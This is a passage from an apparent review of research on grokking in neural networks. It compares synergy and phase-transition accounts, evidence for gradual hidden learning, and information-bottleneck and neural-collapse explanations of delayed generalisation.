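The first term measures how well the feature predicts itself, and the sum adds up how well each part predicts it individually. For the parity, Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1. A positive value indicates emergence, but a negative one is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information more than once and enough redundancy can outweigh real synergy. For example, if three parts are copies of a single bit that never changes, and V is that bit, then Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2.

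All of these results depend on how one divides the system into parts. If one describes the two-bit system by its first bit and its parity, the parity becomes a part that predicts the future by itself, so no synergy is left. Mediano and colleagues regard this dependence as appropriate in a theory of parts and wholes, but it means that the conclusion for a neural network could change if the parts are single neurons instead of ten clusters. Some synergy may also be easy to find, since *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) reports that synergy is prevalent in large systems in general. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing O-information measurements with a random baseline of the same size.

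Clauw and colleagues did not run any of the three tests, which all compare a system's present with its future. Their O-information comes from a single point in training, and their network has no dynamics of its own because each input passes through it once. To apply the tests, someone would have to decide what counts as time, such as the progression through layers or training steps.

### When synergy should rise

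Riedl and Rosas also conjecture that, in grokking, training finds redundant solutions before synergistic ones. When single inputs or neurons are informative about the answer, training can improve the weights right away, because changing one weight reduces the error. When the target is synergistic, changing one weight barely reduces the error until many weights have the right values together. Training should therefore find a synergistic solution only after it reaches a coordinated arrangement of weights by chance. They predict that the O-information of the hidden layer will flip from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and that penalising higher-order dependencies should delay or prevent generalisation but leave memorisation intact. A smooth drift in O-information that follows training accuracy would count against the conjecture.

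They cite the grokking study as partial support, and it does show a shift from redundancy to synergy. But that shift comes in the first emergence phase, and when test accuracy finally rises, synergy falls and redundancy rises. The prediction is also about the hidden layer as a whole, while the published curves show rescaled extremes over many subsets, so they can't be used to determine whether O-information changes sign.

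Later studies have extended this approach to other systems instead of repeating the modular addition experiment. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli, Stramaglia and colleagues (2025) trained a tensor network, a type of model that physicists developed for quantum systems, to distinguish dresses, sneakers and bags in 6 × 6 pixel images. They calculated the O-information of the model's three class scores with a method that doesn't assume normal distributions. It was strongly negative at first and jumped to positive values as accuracy improved, which indicates a shift from synergy to redundancy. O-information stayed negative in a second model, which overfitted satellite images of farmland.

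Riedl and Rosas predict the opposite change, although in hidden representations rather than output scores. The clothing model also probably did not grok, because it never fitted its training data. Its training accuracy levelled off near 70%, and was only about 25% on bags.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked Ψ itself during training. Their network is recurrent (its activity feeds back into it), so it has dynamics that the test can be applied to. It receives ten noisy signals from a hidden three-dimensional system, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor, and has to predict the next step. The signals drive 500 neurons with fixed connections, which feed a trainable layer called a bottleneck. The feature V is a three-number summary of the bottleneck, and the parts are the 500 neurons.

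Over 100 training passes, Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose to its highest value. Networks whose summary was more predictable from its own past, and less predictable from single neurons, made better predictions, including for systems absent from training. Rajpal and Goodman associate this minimum with grokking. But the prediction error fell steadily, without the long plateau and sudden improvement that define grokking in other work. Their estimates also capture only linear dependence, and they say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

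*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also studies modular arithmetic and reaches a similar account by a different method. It describes a redundant network condensing into a small, modular subgraph that matches the algebra of the task, and calls this an internal phase transition. However, it emphasises the network becoming simpler rather than synergy.

### Cooperation and phase transition

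The best physical argument for connecting synergy with a phase transition comes from an earlier paper by two of the three researchers who wrote the grokking study, *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions*. Marinazzo, Angelini and colleagues (2019) simulated the Ising model on a grid of 512 × 512 atoms at 50 temperatures around the critical one. They measured what two neighbours of an atom reveal about its direction, separately and together. As the temperature fell towards the critical value, synergy peaked while the magnet was still disordered, and redundancy peaked at the critical temperature.

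The order is similar in the grokking study, where synergy peaks first and redundancy rises along with test accuracy. Clauw and colleagues do not draw this comparison, but it would give them a reason to expect an early synergy peak. It is only an analogy, though, because the simulations varied temperature as the control parameter and let the magnet settle at each value before measurement, while the grokking study tracks changes over training time. Physicists also knew beforehand that the two-dimensional Ising model has a phase transition, so a synergy peak could serve as a warning of it. A similar peak in a system whose behaviour is unknown does not establish that a transition exists.

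The phrase "emergent phase transition" therefore combines two claims that need different evidence. The emergence claim is that neurons have synergy, meaning that together they carry information about the answer that they lack separately. The phase transition claim is that the change would become perfectly sharp if the system grew without limit. Synergy can occur without a transition, since the two-bit example has a full bit of synergy but nothing that could become sharper. High synergy also doesn't identify a transition, because in the Ising model redundancy rather than synergy peaks at the critical temperature.

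To support the physical claim, Clauw and colleagues would have needed to test networks of several sizes, but they kept the width, the depth and p the same throughout and list wider and deeper networks as future work. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) studied two models of rule learning that are simple enough to solve exactly, and proved, without using synergy, that grokking in them is a phase transition. They also derived the probability of grokking, the distribution of the time it takes, and the critical exponents, which describe how quantities change close to the transition.

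## The case for gradual learning behind a sudden score

### A smooth quantity behind a cut-off

Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so a network could move steadily towards the right answers for a long time without scoring much better. On this view, the network's ability grows gradually even though its score jumps.

In modular addition with p = 97, for example, identifying the answer takes about 6.6 bits of information. Suppose a model steadily rules out wrong answers and guesses among the rest. After gaining b bits, it has 97/2ᵇ candidates left, so its accuracy is 2ᵇ/97.

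| Bits gained | Candidates left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 1% |
| 2 | 24 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 16% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 66% |
| 6.6 | 1 | 100% |

Half of the information, 3.3 bits, gives an accuracy of only about 10%. Each further bit doubles the accuracy, so the last one takes it from 50% to 100%. If the model gained information at a constant rate of one bit every 1,000 steps, its accuracy would stay below about 10% for the first 3,300 steps, and half of its total improvement would come in the last 1,000.

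The example often fails to match the test loss seen in real grokking runs. Test loss, measured in bits, is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. In the example, it would fall steadily, as 6.6 − b. In real runs, it often rises during memorisation, and it can exceed the 6.6 bits of an even guess, because the network comes to assign high probability to wrong answers. So the network's output need not gain information steadily. Any steady progress must be in the internal representation, and something must keep it from improving the output.

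### Hidden progress in learning parities

The parity experiments of Barak and colleagues were early evidence for progress of this kind. Their networks had to find k relevant positions in a string of n bits. In the main experiments they saw fresh random strings at every step, so memorisation could not explain the plateau. A cut-off in the scoring could not explain it either, because the loss was flat as well as the error.

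In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start of training. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, so this suggests that training does not just search at random until it gets lucky. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which random strings the network saw.

The proposed explanation is that the gradient (the direction in which training changes the weights) carries a weak signal about the relevant positions from the start, and training amplifies it step by step. The weights' distance from their starting values grew gradually throughout the plateau.

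They proved this for an idealised network, which divides the input into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. All the weights start at 1. On average over all strings, only the weights on the relevant bits change, and each of them follows

dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹.

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. The irrelevant bits in a group of m act as noise of size about √m. With m = 10,000 the noise is about 100, and the error drops below 49% only when w reaches about 35, at t ≈ 0.97, then falls to zero just before t = 1. The network therefore does little better than guessing for about 97% of its training time, and Barak and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as the groups grow.

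The calculation also shows that gradual learning can happen at an uneven rate. The weight w changes smoothly, but it takes 97% of the time to grow from 1 to 35 and the remaining 3% to grow from 35 to almost 10,000. In this case, the hidden quantity rises suddenly as well as the score.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives a similar theory for networks that first fit their training data using irrelevant features. The useful feature starts with a small strength θ₀, and in one of the cases covered the length of the plateau grows roughly as

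T ≈ ℓ ln(1/θ₀) / (1 − β),

where ℓ is a basic timescale and β reflects the strength of weight decay. Exponential growth from a small start would give the same formula. The plateau also gets longer as the useful signal gets weaker. Weight decay lengthens the delay here, and above a certain level it prevents generalisation altogether, whereas in the account of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark it shortens the delay. The two results need not conflict, since weight decay can both hold back a useful feature and remove a memorised solution.

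The same task can also be learned without a plateau. In wide networks with polynomial activations, Barak and colleagues saw the error fall at a roughly constant rate from the start. When they used small, fixed training sets with weight decay, they reliably got grokking.

### A circuit that forms before test accuracy rises

For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could say what was accumulating. They worked out that their trained transformer adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

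1. It represents a as an angle, 2πka/113, by storing the angle's sine and cosine, and does the same for b. It does this for a few values of k, known as key frequencies. The main network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It multiplies these sines and cosines to get those of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the key frequencies.

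Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998. The wrong answers that come close differ between frequencies, so adding five waves gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than any other. The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the output. Removing any key frequency increased the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

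They then applied two measures to earlier points in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output, so it tracks the general algorithm. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed, so it tracks how well the network can do by memorisation alone.

| Stage | Passes through the training set | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
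|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The middle stage is the main evidence for gradual learning. Neither training loss nor test loss changes much during those 8,000 passes, but the rise in excluded loss means the network relies more and more on the general algorithm, even for sums it had already memorised. In the cleanup stage, weight decay removes the now redundant memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies the same two measures to networks that learn other group operations and also finds that restricted loss starts to fall before grokking.

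A rough calculation shows how memorisation could hide a working algorithm. Suppose that on unseen sums the algorithm adds g to the correct answer's score, while the memorised part adds random noise of standard deviation s to all 113 scores. The largest of the 112 noise values on wrong answers is typically about 2.5s, so a wrong answer usually scores highest until g reaches about that size. Accuracy is about 8% when g = s, 50% when g = 2.5s and 90% when g = 4s. Cutting the noise to a quarter could therefore raise accuracy from 8% to 90% without improving the algorithm. It would also lower test loss, which the candidate-elimination example can't explain.

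Some of what Nanda and colleagues measured did not change smoothly, however. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation but sharply during cleanup. The key frequencies also came to dominate the weights abruptly during cleanup, and restricted loss had an inflection point when grokking began. The researchers conclude that grokking is the gradual amplification of a mechanism followed by the removal of memorised components, "rather than being a sudden shift". Their data support a gradual build-up much better than a gradual removal. They still use the language of phase transitions, referring in the published abstract to "the grokking phase transition".

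### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

A similar dispute concerns language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that these abilities usually seem to appear suddenly because of the metric used to measure them.

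In their model, the probability of getting a single token (a digit, say) right improves smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens and scores only when all of them are right, accuracy is about

(probability of one correct token)ᴸ.

When an answer counts as correct only if all five of its tokens are right, raising the probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens is proportional to the error per token, so it falls from 2.5 to 0.5 without a similar jump.

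Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps in performance became smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The jumps they examined in another model family, LaMDA, disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer.

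This argument applies only partly to grokking. It concerns model size rather than training time, and it relies largely on answers with several tokens, whereas the answer in the standard grokking task is a single symbol. The only part that still applies is that accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that Wei's team found loss generally improved smoothly where accuracy jumped, but a few tasks, including modular arithmetic, also jumped under metrics with partial credit. Berti and colleagues think Schaeffer and colleagues overstate their case. For example, the GPT-3 curves look smooth partly because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% is easy to miss. The survey also cites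 a study by Du and colleagues in which jumps on multiple-choice tests persisted under the Brier score.

The most useful later result is that a smooth average can conceal sharp differences between runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, even when the researchers scored them by loss instead of accuracy. The share of successful runs increased gradually with size. The successful group itself appeared abruptly, though, once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on.)

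Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. They reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times, each time retraining it on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored almost zero because they had not learned the answer format, while those that had learned it scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The losses also split into two groups (p < 0.001). If grokking runs vary in the same way, averaging them could make a sharp change look gradual, so evidence for gradual learning should come from individual runs.

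In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied individual training runs of the Pythia language models. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between checkpoints usually 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement.

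A probability has no cut-off, so this result is a problem for the view that metrics explain all sudden jumps. It is not decisive, since a probability whose logarithm rises steadily also looks flat and then steep on an ordinary plot. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers to compute 16 parities at once, and the loss for individual outputs had long plateaus and sharp drops. Each output depends on three bits, much as in the experiments of Barak and colleagues, who would expect hidden progress during such plateaus. When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the right bits, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately.

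### Label information during the plateau

One way to test the gradual view is to measure how much information about the answer a simple method can extract from a hidden layer. This amount can grow during training. The total information doesn't help, because a layer that responds differently to every pair (a, b) already determines the answer and so carries all 6.6 bits, even when the weights are random.

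One such method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained probes on five sizes of transformer as they learned eight tasks. One task was to find the remainder when a number is divided by 7, 11 or 13. At the last checkpoint before the models could reliably answer half of these questions correctly, the models scored 46–50%, while the probes identified about 80% of the answer tokens correctly.

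The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The probes were scored on each token and the models only on complete answers, so some of the difference is the effect Schaeffer and colleagues describe. A probe also learns from its own training examples, and on one easy task (comparing two numbers) it did well even when the model's weights were random. More importantly for grokking, Billa generated new training data throughout, so these models had no fixed set of examples to memorise, and a model scoring 46% is not on a plateau near chance. In Billa's other comparison, which is closer to the threshold argument, the log-probability of the right answer crossed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%.

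Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied grokking itself, on modular addition, permutations and parities. They separated the final layer, which turns internal activity into answers, from the rest of the network. To measure the quality of the internal representation, they grouped inputs by correct answer and projected the activity onto random directions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions that leaves the groups linearly separable at least half the time. A lower value means the groups are easier to tell apart.

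The critical dimension fell throughout training. Depending on the task and type of network, roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training inputs came before test accuracy started to rise, compared with only 5–50% on test inputs. The test inputs matter more for generalisation, and in some networks nearly all of the fall on them came during or after the jump in test accuracy. So these results support gradual learning much more in some cases than in others.

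Chou and colleagues also suggest why a better representation doesn't immediately improve the output. The final layer adapts faster than the rest of the network, and before the jump its updates favour the training examples. This bias was largest around when training accuracy reached 100% and faded as test accuracy rose. It was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok.

Their method gave the opposite result for the handwritten digits on which Liu and colleagues had produced grokking. During the delay, the critical dimension rose and a linear probe became less accurate, so the representation was getting worse. Chou and colleagues consider this case an artefact of the large initial weights and small training set. At minimum, it shows that a network that improves after a long plateau wasn't necessarily making hidden progress during the plateau.

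Description length offers another way to count bits. In prequential coding, a model predicts each new label before training on it, and the cost of encoding n labels is

Σ −log₂ (probability the model gave to the correct label).

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses this type of code to measure how much generalisable information a model absorbs, but specifies that the measure concerns the model's predictions, not its internal representations. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the losses in the sum are in effect estimates of test loss. Such a measure would therefore miss the progress at issue here, in which a circuit forms while test loss stays flat.

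### Hindsight, finite networks and test loss

Restricted loss can be calculated only after training, because it depends on the key frequencies of the finished network. A measure chosen because it looks good at the end of training has to improve at some point, so the improvement alone is weak evidence. The timing is better evidence, because restricted loss improves thousands of passes before test loss does, and its definition doesn't require that. The critical dimension largely avoids this reliance on the finished network, since it requires only the correct labels, but it can't show which algorithm the network is learning.

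A smooth curve for a single value of p is consistent with both gradual learning and a phase transition, because even a real transition looks smooth in a finite system.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, relay an observation that grokking often looks striking because of the choice of metric, and that plots of loss are less remarkable. That may be true of many examples, but metric choice can't explain the sudden change in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, because its test loss also dropped suddenly. The objection doesn't undermine Nanda and colleagues' account, which relies on memorised components masking the algorithm, not on a cut-off in the score. But their account places the sudden change in the cleanup stage without fully explaining why cleanup is so fast. Weight decay acts at every step, yet it reduced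 the weights only gradually during the 8,000 passes of circuit formation.

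## The case for slow compression after memorisation

In the last stage of the runs that Nanda and colleagues studied, weight decay removed a memorised solution that was no longer needed. The third account of grokking holds that the slow loss of memorised detail is what causes generalisation. Some researchers look for this compression in the network's internal activity, where information theory defines it exactly, while others look for it in the complexity of the network itself.

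### Label information and superfluous information

Let X be the input, Y the correct answer and Z the activity of a hidden layer. A good layer should carry plenty of information about Y, but it doesn't need everything about X. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, turns this idea into a trade-off. The best representation is the one that minimises

I(Z; X) − β I(Z; Y),

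where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth.

It may seem odd that a network could learn by losing information. But Z depends on Y only through X, so

I(Z; X) = I(Z; Y) + I(Z; X | Y).

The last term is the superfluous information, which is whatever the layer reveals about the input to someone who already knows the answer. Substituting the identity into the objective gives

I(Z; X | Y) − (β − 1) I(Z; Y).

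For β above 1, the objective therefore rewards label information and penalises superfluous information.

For addition mod 97, a random input pair carries log₂ 9,409 ≈ 13.2 bits. Of these, 6.6 bits determine the answer, and the other 6.6 identify which of the 97 pairs with that answer was drawn. A layer that responds differently to every pair carries all 13.2 bits, while a layer that responds only to the sum carries 6.6. A noisy layer might start with 2 bits about the answer and 6 other bits about the input, then end with 6.6 bits about the answer and 0.4 other bits. Its information about the answer would more than triple while its total information about the input fell from 8 bits to 7.

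### Fitting and compression in a transformer

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted I(Z; X) against I(Z; Y) during training, which is known as the information plane. They reported a short fitting phase in which both quantities rise, then a much longer compression phase in which information about the input falls. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, argue that grokking goes through the same two phases.

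A two-layer transformer was trained for a million steps on modular division, using 40% of the table, and on the composition of permutations of five objects (the group S₅), using half of it. On division, the training error had almost vanished by about 5,000 steps, but the network took about 100,000 to generalise. The information about the input peaked around the end of fitting, at about the same time in both layers, then fell until the test loss reached zero.

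On S₅, the peak came much later, at about 100,000 steps, and the information did not settle until between 300,000 and a million steps. In both tasks, the peak came when test loss began to fall. The measure therefore did not indicate generalisation any earlier than test loss did, although it peaked well before the network had finished generalising.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh used no weight decay in their main runs. Adding some made the networks grok sooner, and the timings still matched. They suspect that compression is slow because it is a side effect of standard training, which minimises a loss that is already close to zero. If so, training that deliberately encouraged compression might shorten the delay. They compare compression to the renormalisation group, a method in physics that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail, but describe both the comparison and the two-phase account as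 hypotheses.

The article gives the modulus as 96, which is strange for division because only 32 of the 96 possible divisors have an inverse. It may be a mistake for 97, the prime that Power and colleagues used. The method of estimating mutual information is a larger concern. The researchers sorted each hidden neuron's activations into bins, counted how often each bin occurred with each input, and calculated the mutual information from the counts. This method, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also used, had already been disputed for a long time.

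### What binned estimates measure

A trained network is deterministic, so a layer identifies the input perfectly if different inputs produce different activity, however slight the difference. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that I(X; Z) is then constant for a finite set of inputs and infinite for continuous ones. This is true for almost all weights if the activation function always rises with its input, as does tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used such a network with 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was 12 bits throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the curves with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened out at 12 bits.

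For modular addition, the same argument gives 13.2 bits before and after grokking. ReLU can merge inputs because it turns every negative value into zero, but two inputs become indistinguishable only if every neuron in the layer gives the same output for both.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the fall in measured information mainly to the activation function. They reproduced the original result with tanh neurons and 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. When they switched to ReLU with 100 bins, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

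A single neuron is enough to show why. Its input is a normally distributed number multiplied by a weight w:

1. When w is small, all the activations are close to 0 and fill only a few bins, so the estimate is low.
2. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises.
3. When w is very large, tanh pushes nearly every activation close to −1 or 1. Only two bins are in regular use, and the estimate falls to about 1 bit.

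ReLU's output has no upper limit. Half of the inputs give 0, and the outputs for the other half spread out further as w grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression comes from the randomness of training on small batches. Training on all the data at every step produced about the same compression, so the randomness was not the main cause. In another experiment, only some of the inputs were relevant to the task. The hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant inputs while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards. This is some evidence against theories that use compression to explain delayed generalisation.

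Because the activity is a function of the input, the binned mutual information is the entropy of the bins, which falls when activations gather in fewer of them. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore interpret it as a measure of clustering. They checked this by adding a little random noise to every neuron, which makes the true mutual information finite and lets it vary. In one example, a single neuron had to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. The noisy responses to the four inputs first moved apart, then the three from the same class merged again. The mutual information dropped each time two groups merged.

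The results also depend heavily on the bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, shows that if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most points land in one bin and the estimates of both input and label information drop to nearly zero. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found the opposite error in ReLU networks, where fixed bins consistently understated compression. Later work summarised in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found compression in some ReLU networks and in VGG16, a large image classifier, so the claim that ReLU networks never compress was too strong.

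*Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids binning by using networks that compute with coarsely rounded numbers. All computers round numbers, so in principle anyone can calculate a network's exact mutual information. But at ordinary precision the rounding is so fine that layers lose almost no information. With coarser rounding, different inputs can produce exactly the same activity, so the network loses the distinction between them.

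The grokking curves of de Mello Koch and Ghosh are therefore best read as evidence that each neuron's activations became more concentrated. The timing of this change may matter, but the change doesn't show that the layer lost any information about its input. Estimating information one neuron at a time also misses information present only in the neurons' joint activity, and on this task that could be most of the information about the answer.

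### Noise and neural collapse

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, build the noise into the definition. Let g(X) be the activity of the last hidden layer, and divide it by its largest possible length so that the overall scale doesn't matter. Call the result g̃(X), and add normally distributed noise with a small standard deviation σ to each of its components. The noisy version is Z. Its superfluous information then satisfies

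I(Z; X | Y) ≤ v / (2σ²),

where v is the within-class variance, the average squared distance between g̃(X) and the mean for its class. The bound is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits.

The proof has three steps:

1. Write I(Z; X | Y) as the entropy of Z given the class, minus the entropy of Z given the exact input. The second entropy is just that of the noise.
2. Replace the first entropy with that of a normal distribution with the same covariance, which is the largest it could be. This gives a fairly tight bound, ½ ln |C/σ² + 1| averaged over the classes, where C is a class's covariance matrix and 1 the identity matrix.
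3. Replace the log-determinant with the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, v/σ², which is never smaller.

If all members of a class produce the same activity, v is zero and so is the superfluous information. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this state in 2020 as part of neural collapse, in which, late in training, each class's representations shrink towards a single point, the points for different classes become equally spaced, and the final layer's weights line up with them. Sakamoto and Sato focus mostly on the shrinking.

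The value of the bound depends on the noise. With v = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, it is 0.5 nats, or 0.7 bits. With σ = 0.01, it is 72 bits for the same network. If all the variance is in one direction, the tighter formula from step 2 gives only 3.3 bits at σ = 0.01, so the simple bound can be very loose. Reducing the variance in any direction lowers both bounds at every noise level, so whether a bound rises or falls is more informative than its value in bits.

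The choice of noise also affects when compression seems to happen. Members of a class become hard to tell apart only once the distances between them are about as small as σ. If these distances shrink by a constant percentage per step, a smaller σ means a later drop in information. Goldfeld and colleagues found that with enough noise, the drop could disappear, because members of a class were indistinguishable from the start.

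Within-class variance also limits the test error. With two classes, let m be the distance from a class mean to the boundary between them, and v the variance of that class. If the mean is on the correct side, the share of its members on the wrong side is at most

1 / (1 + m²/v).

With m = 0.3, this limit is 50% at v = 0.09, 10% at v = 0.01 and about 1% at v = 0.001. With more classes, the limit is the sum of the limits for each wrong answer.

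These formulas use the variance over all possible inputs, but training acts only on the training set. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the gap between this variance and the variance on the training set shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples per class. With 100 examples per class, 1/√n is 0.1, but the other factors raise the bound above 1. The rescaled variance can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this size, and experiments are needed to determine whether collapse on the training set carries over to new inputs.

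### Separate time scales for fitting and collapse

The last step in the theory explains why collapse might come late. Sakamoto and Sato show that, under gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ, a network fits its training data within about 1/η steps and its representations collapse within about 1/(λη) steps, each multiplied by a logarithm of the required accuracy.

The second time scale comes from the last two layers of weights. Collapse requires them to be balanced, meaning roughly that they have the same strength in each direction. If they are balanced and the network gives the same output for every member of a class, the activity feeding into the final layer must also be about the same for all of them. Fitting the training data does almost nothing to correct an imbalance, and weight decay removes only a fraction of about λη of it at each step.

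With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, the time scale is 1,000 steps for fitting and 100,000 for collapse. Cutting the weight decay tenfold, to 0.001, raises the time scale for collapse to a million steps but leaves the one for fitting unchanged.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the time to collapse, so collapse could happen sooner. The proof for the fitting stage assumes squared error, a first layer at least as wide as the number of training examples, and an activation function whose slope never reaches zero, which excludes ReLU. According to Sakamoto and Sato, the collapse stage doesn't need these assumptions once the network has fitted its data.

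Their main experiment doesn't meet the assumptions about width and activation function. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Following Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, they made the initial weights eight times larger than usual to produce grokking. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy was 88% after 100,000 steps. Early on, the network separated the training images of 0s and 1s, but its responses to unseen images were so spread out that many fell on the wrong side of the boundary. By 100,000 steps, its responses to each class of training images had collapsed almost to a point, and its responses to unseen images had also moved closer together.

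At every weight decay tested, the within-class variance of the training images fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted the data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The same was true for a set of clothing images. These results fit the theory well, leaving aside whether a network has to collapse to generalise.

The information estimates are weaker evidence. Sakamoto and Sato compressed each image to four numbers with a second neural network, and each hidden representation to four numbers by keeping the main directions of variation. They then estimated entropies from the distances between neighbouring points. The estimated superfluous information fell during training, sooner with stronger weight decay. But some of the estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Sakamoto and Sato explain that the method estimates several entropies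 separately and then subtracts them, so the errors don't cancel. A different measure of statistical dependence, based on similarities between pairs of examples, also fell, so the downward trend is credible even though the estimated number of bits is not.

Sakamoto and Sato did not see grokking in their convolutional network, their small transformer for images or their transformers for text. In the convolutional network, within-class variance was already low by the time the network fitted the training data, so there was no delay to explain. In the image transformer, within-class variance and test accuracy followed different trends, but they matched better after Sakamoto and Sato divided the variance by the distances between classes.

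They also left out modular arithmetic because, they argued, its answers are ordered numbers, which makes it more like regression than classification. This reason is questionable, since the standard set-up presents the numbers as arbitrary symbols. Their theory therefore remains untested on the task where grokking is best understood.

Other studies have measured how the delay depends on weight decay (λ) and learning rate (η) in modular arithmetic, but they did not test collapse. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied both settings and found that the delay multiplied by λη averaged 9.58, which would be about 9,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) trained small transformers and fitted a power law to each setting separately. The delay was proportional to 1/η^1.02 and 1/λ^1.26, so cutting the weight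 decay tenfold would multiply the delay by about 18 instead of 10. The uncertainty in the second exponent allows a factor of anywhere from 11 to 30.

The results in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* are harder to reconcile with a simple 1/η law. Varying the learning rate eightfold changed the delay only about twofold, while varying the overall size of the weights changed it by a factor of ten or more.

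Even a perfect 1/(λη) law would not show that collapse causes the delayed generalisation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features, whose internal representations never change, can also generalise late and follow the same law, since weight decay is slow whatever it acts on. The law also gives an infinite delay without weight decay, as does Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's formula, but de Mello Koch and Ghosh's networks generalised without any. Sakamoto and Sato leave collapse without weight decay for future work.

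### Complexity of the whole network

Another way to look for compression is to ask how complicated a function the network computes. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, start from the fact that a ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula within each. A network that needs fewer formulas is simpler. Their linear mapping number extends this count to networks with smooth activation functions:

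1. Take two inputs and move in a straight line from one to the other. Score how close the output comes to following a straight line too, from 0 to 1.
2. Do this for every pair of inputs and put the scores in a matrix.
3. Take the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues and rescale them to add up to 1, so that they can be treated as probabilities. Calculate their entropy S in bits.
4. The linear mapping number is 2ˢ.

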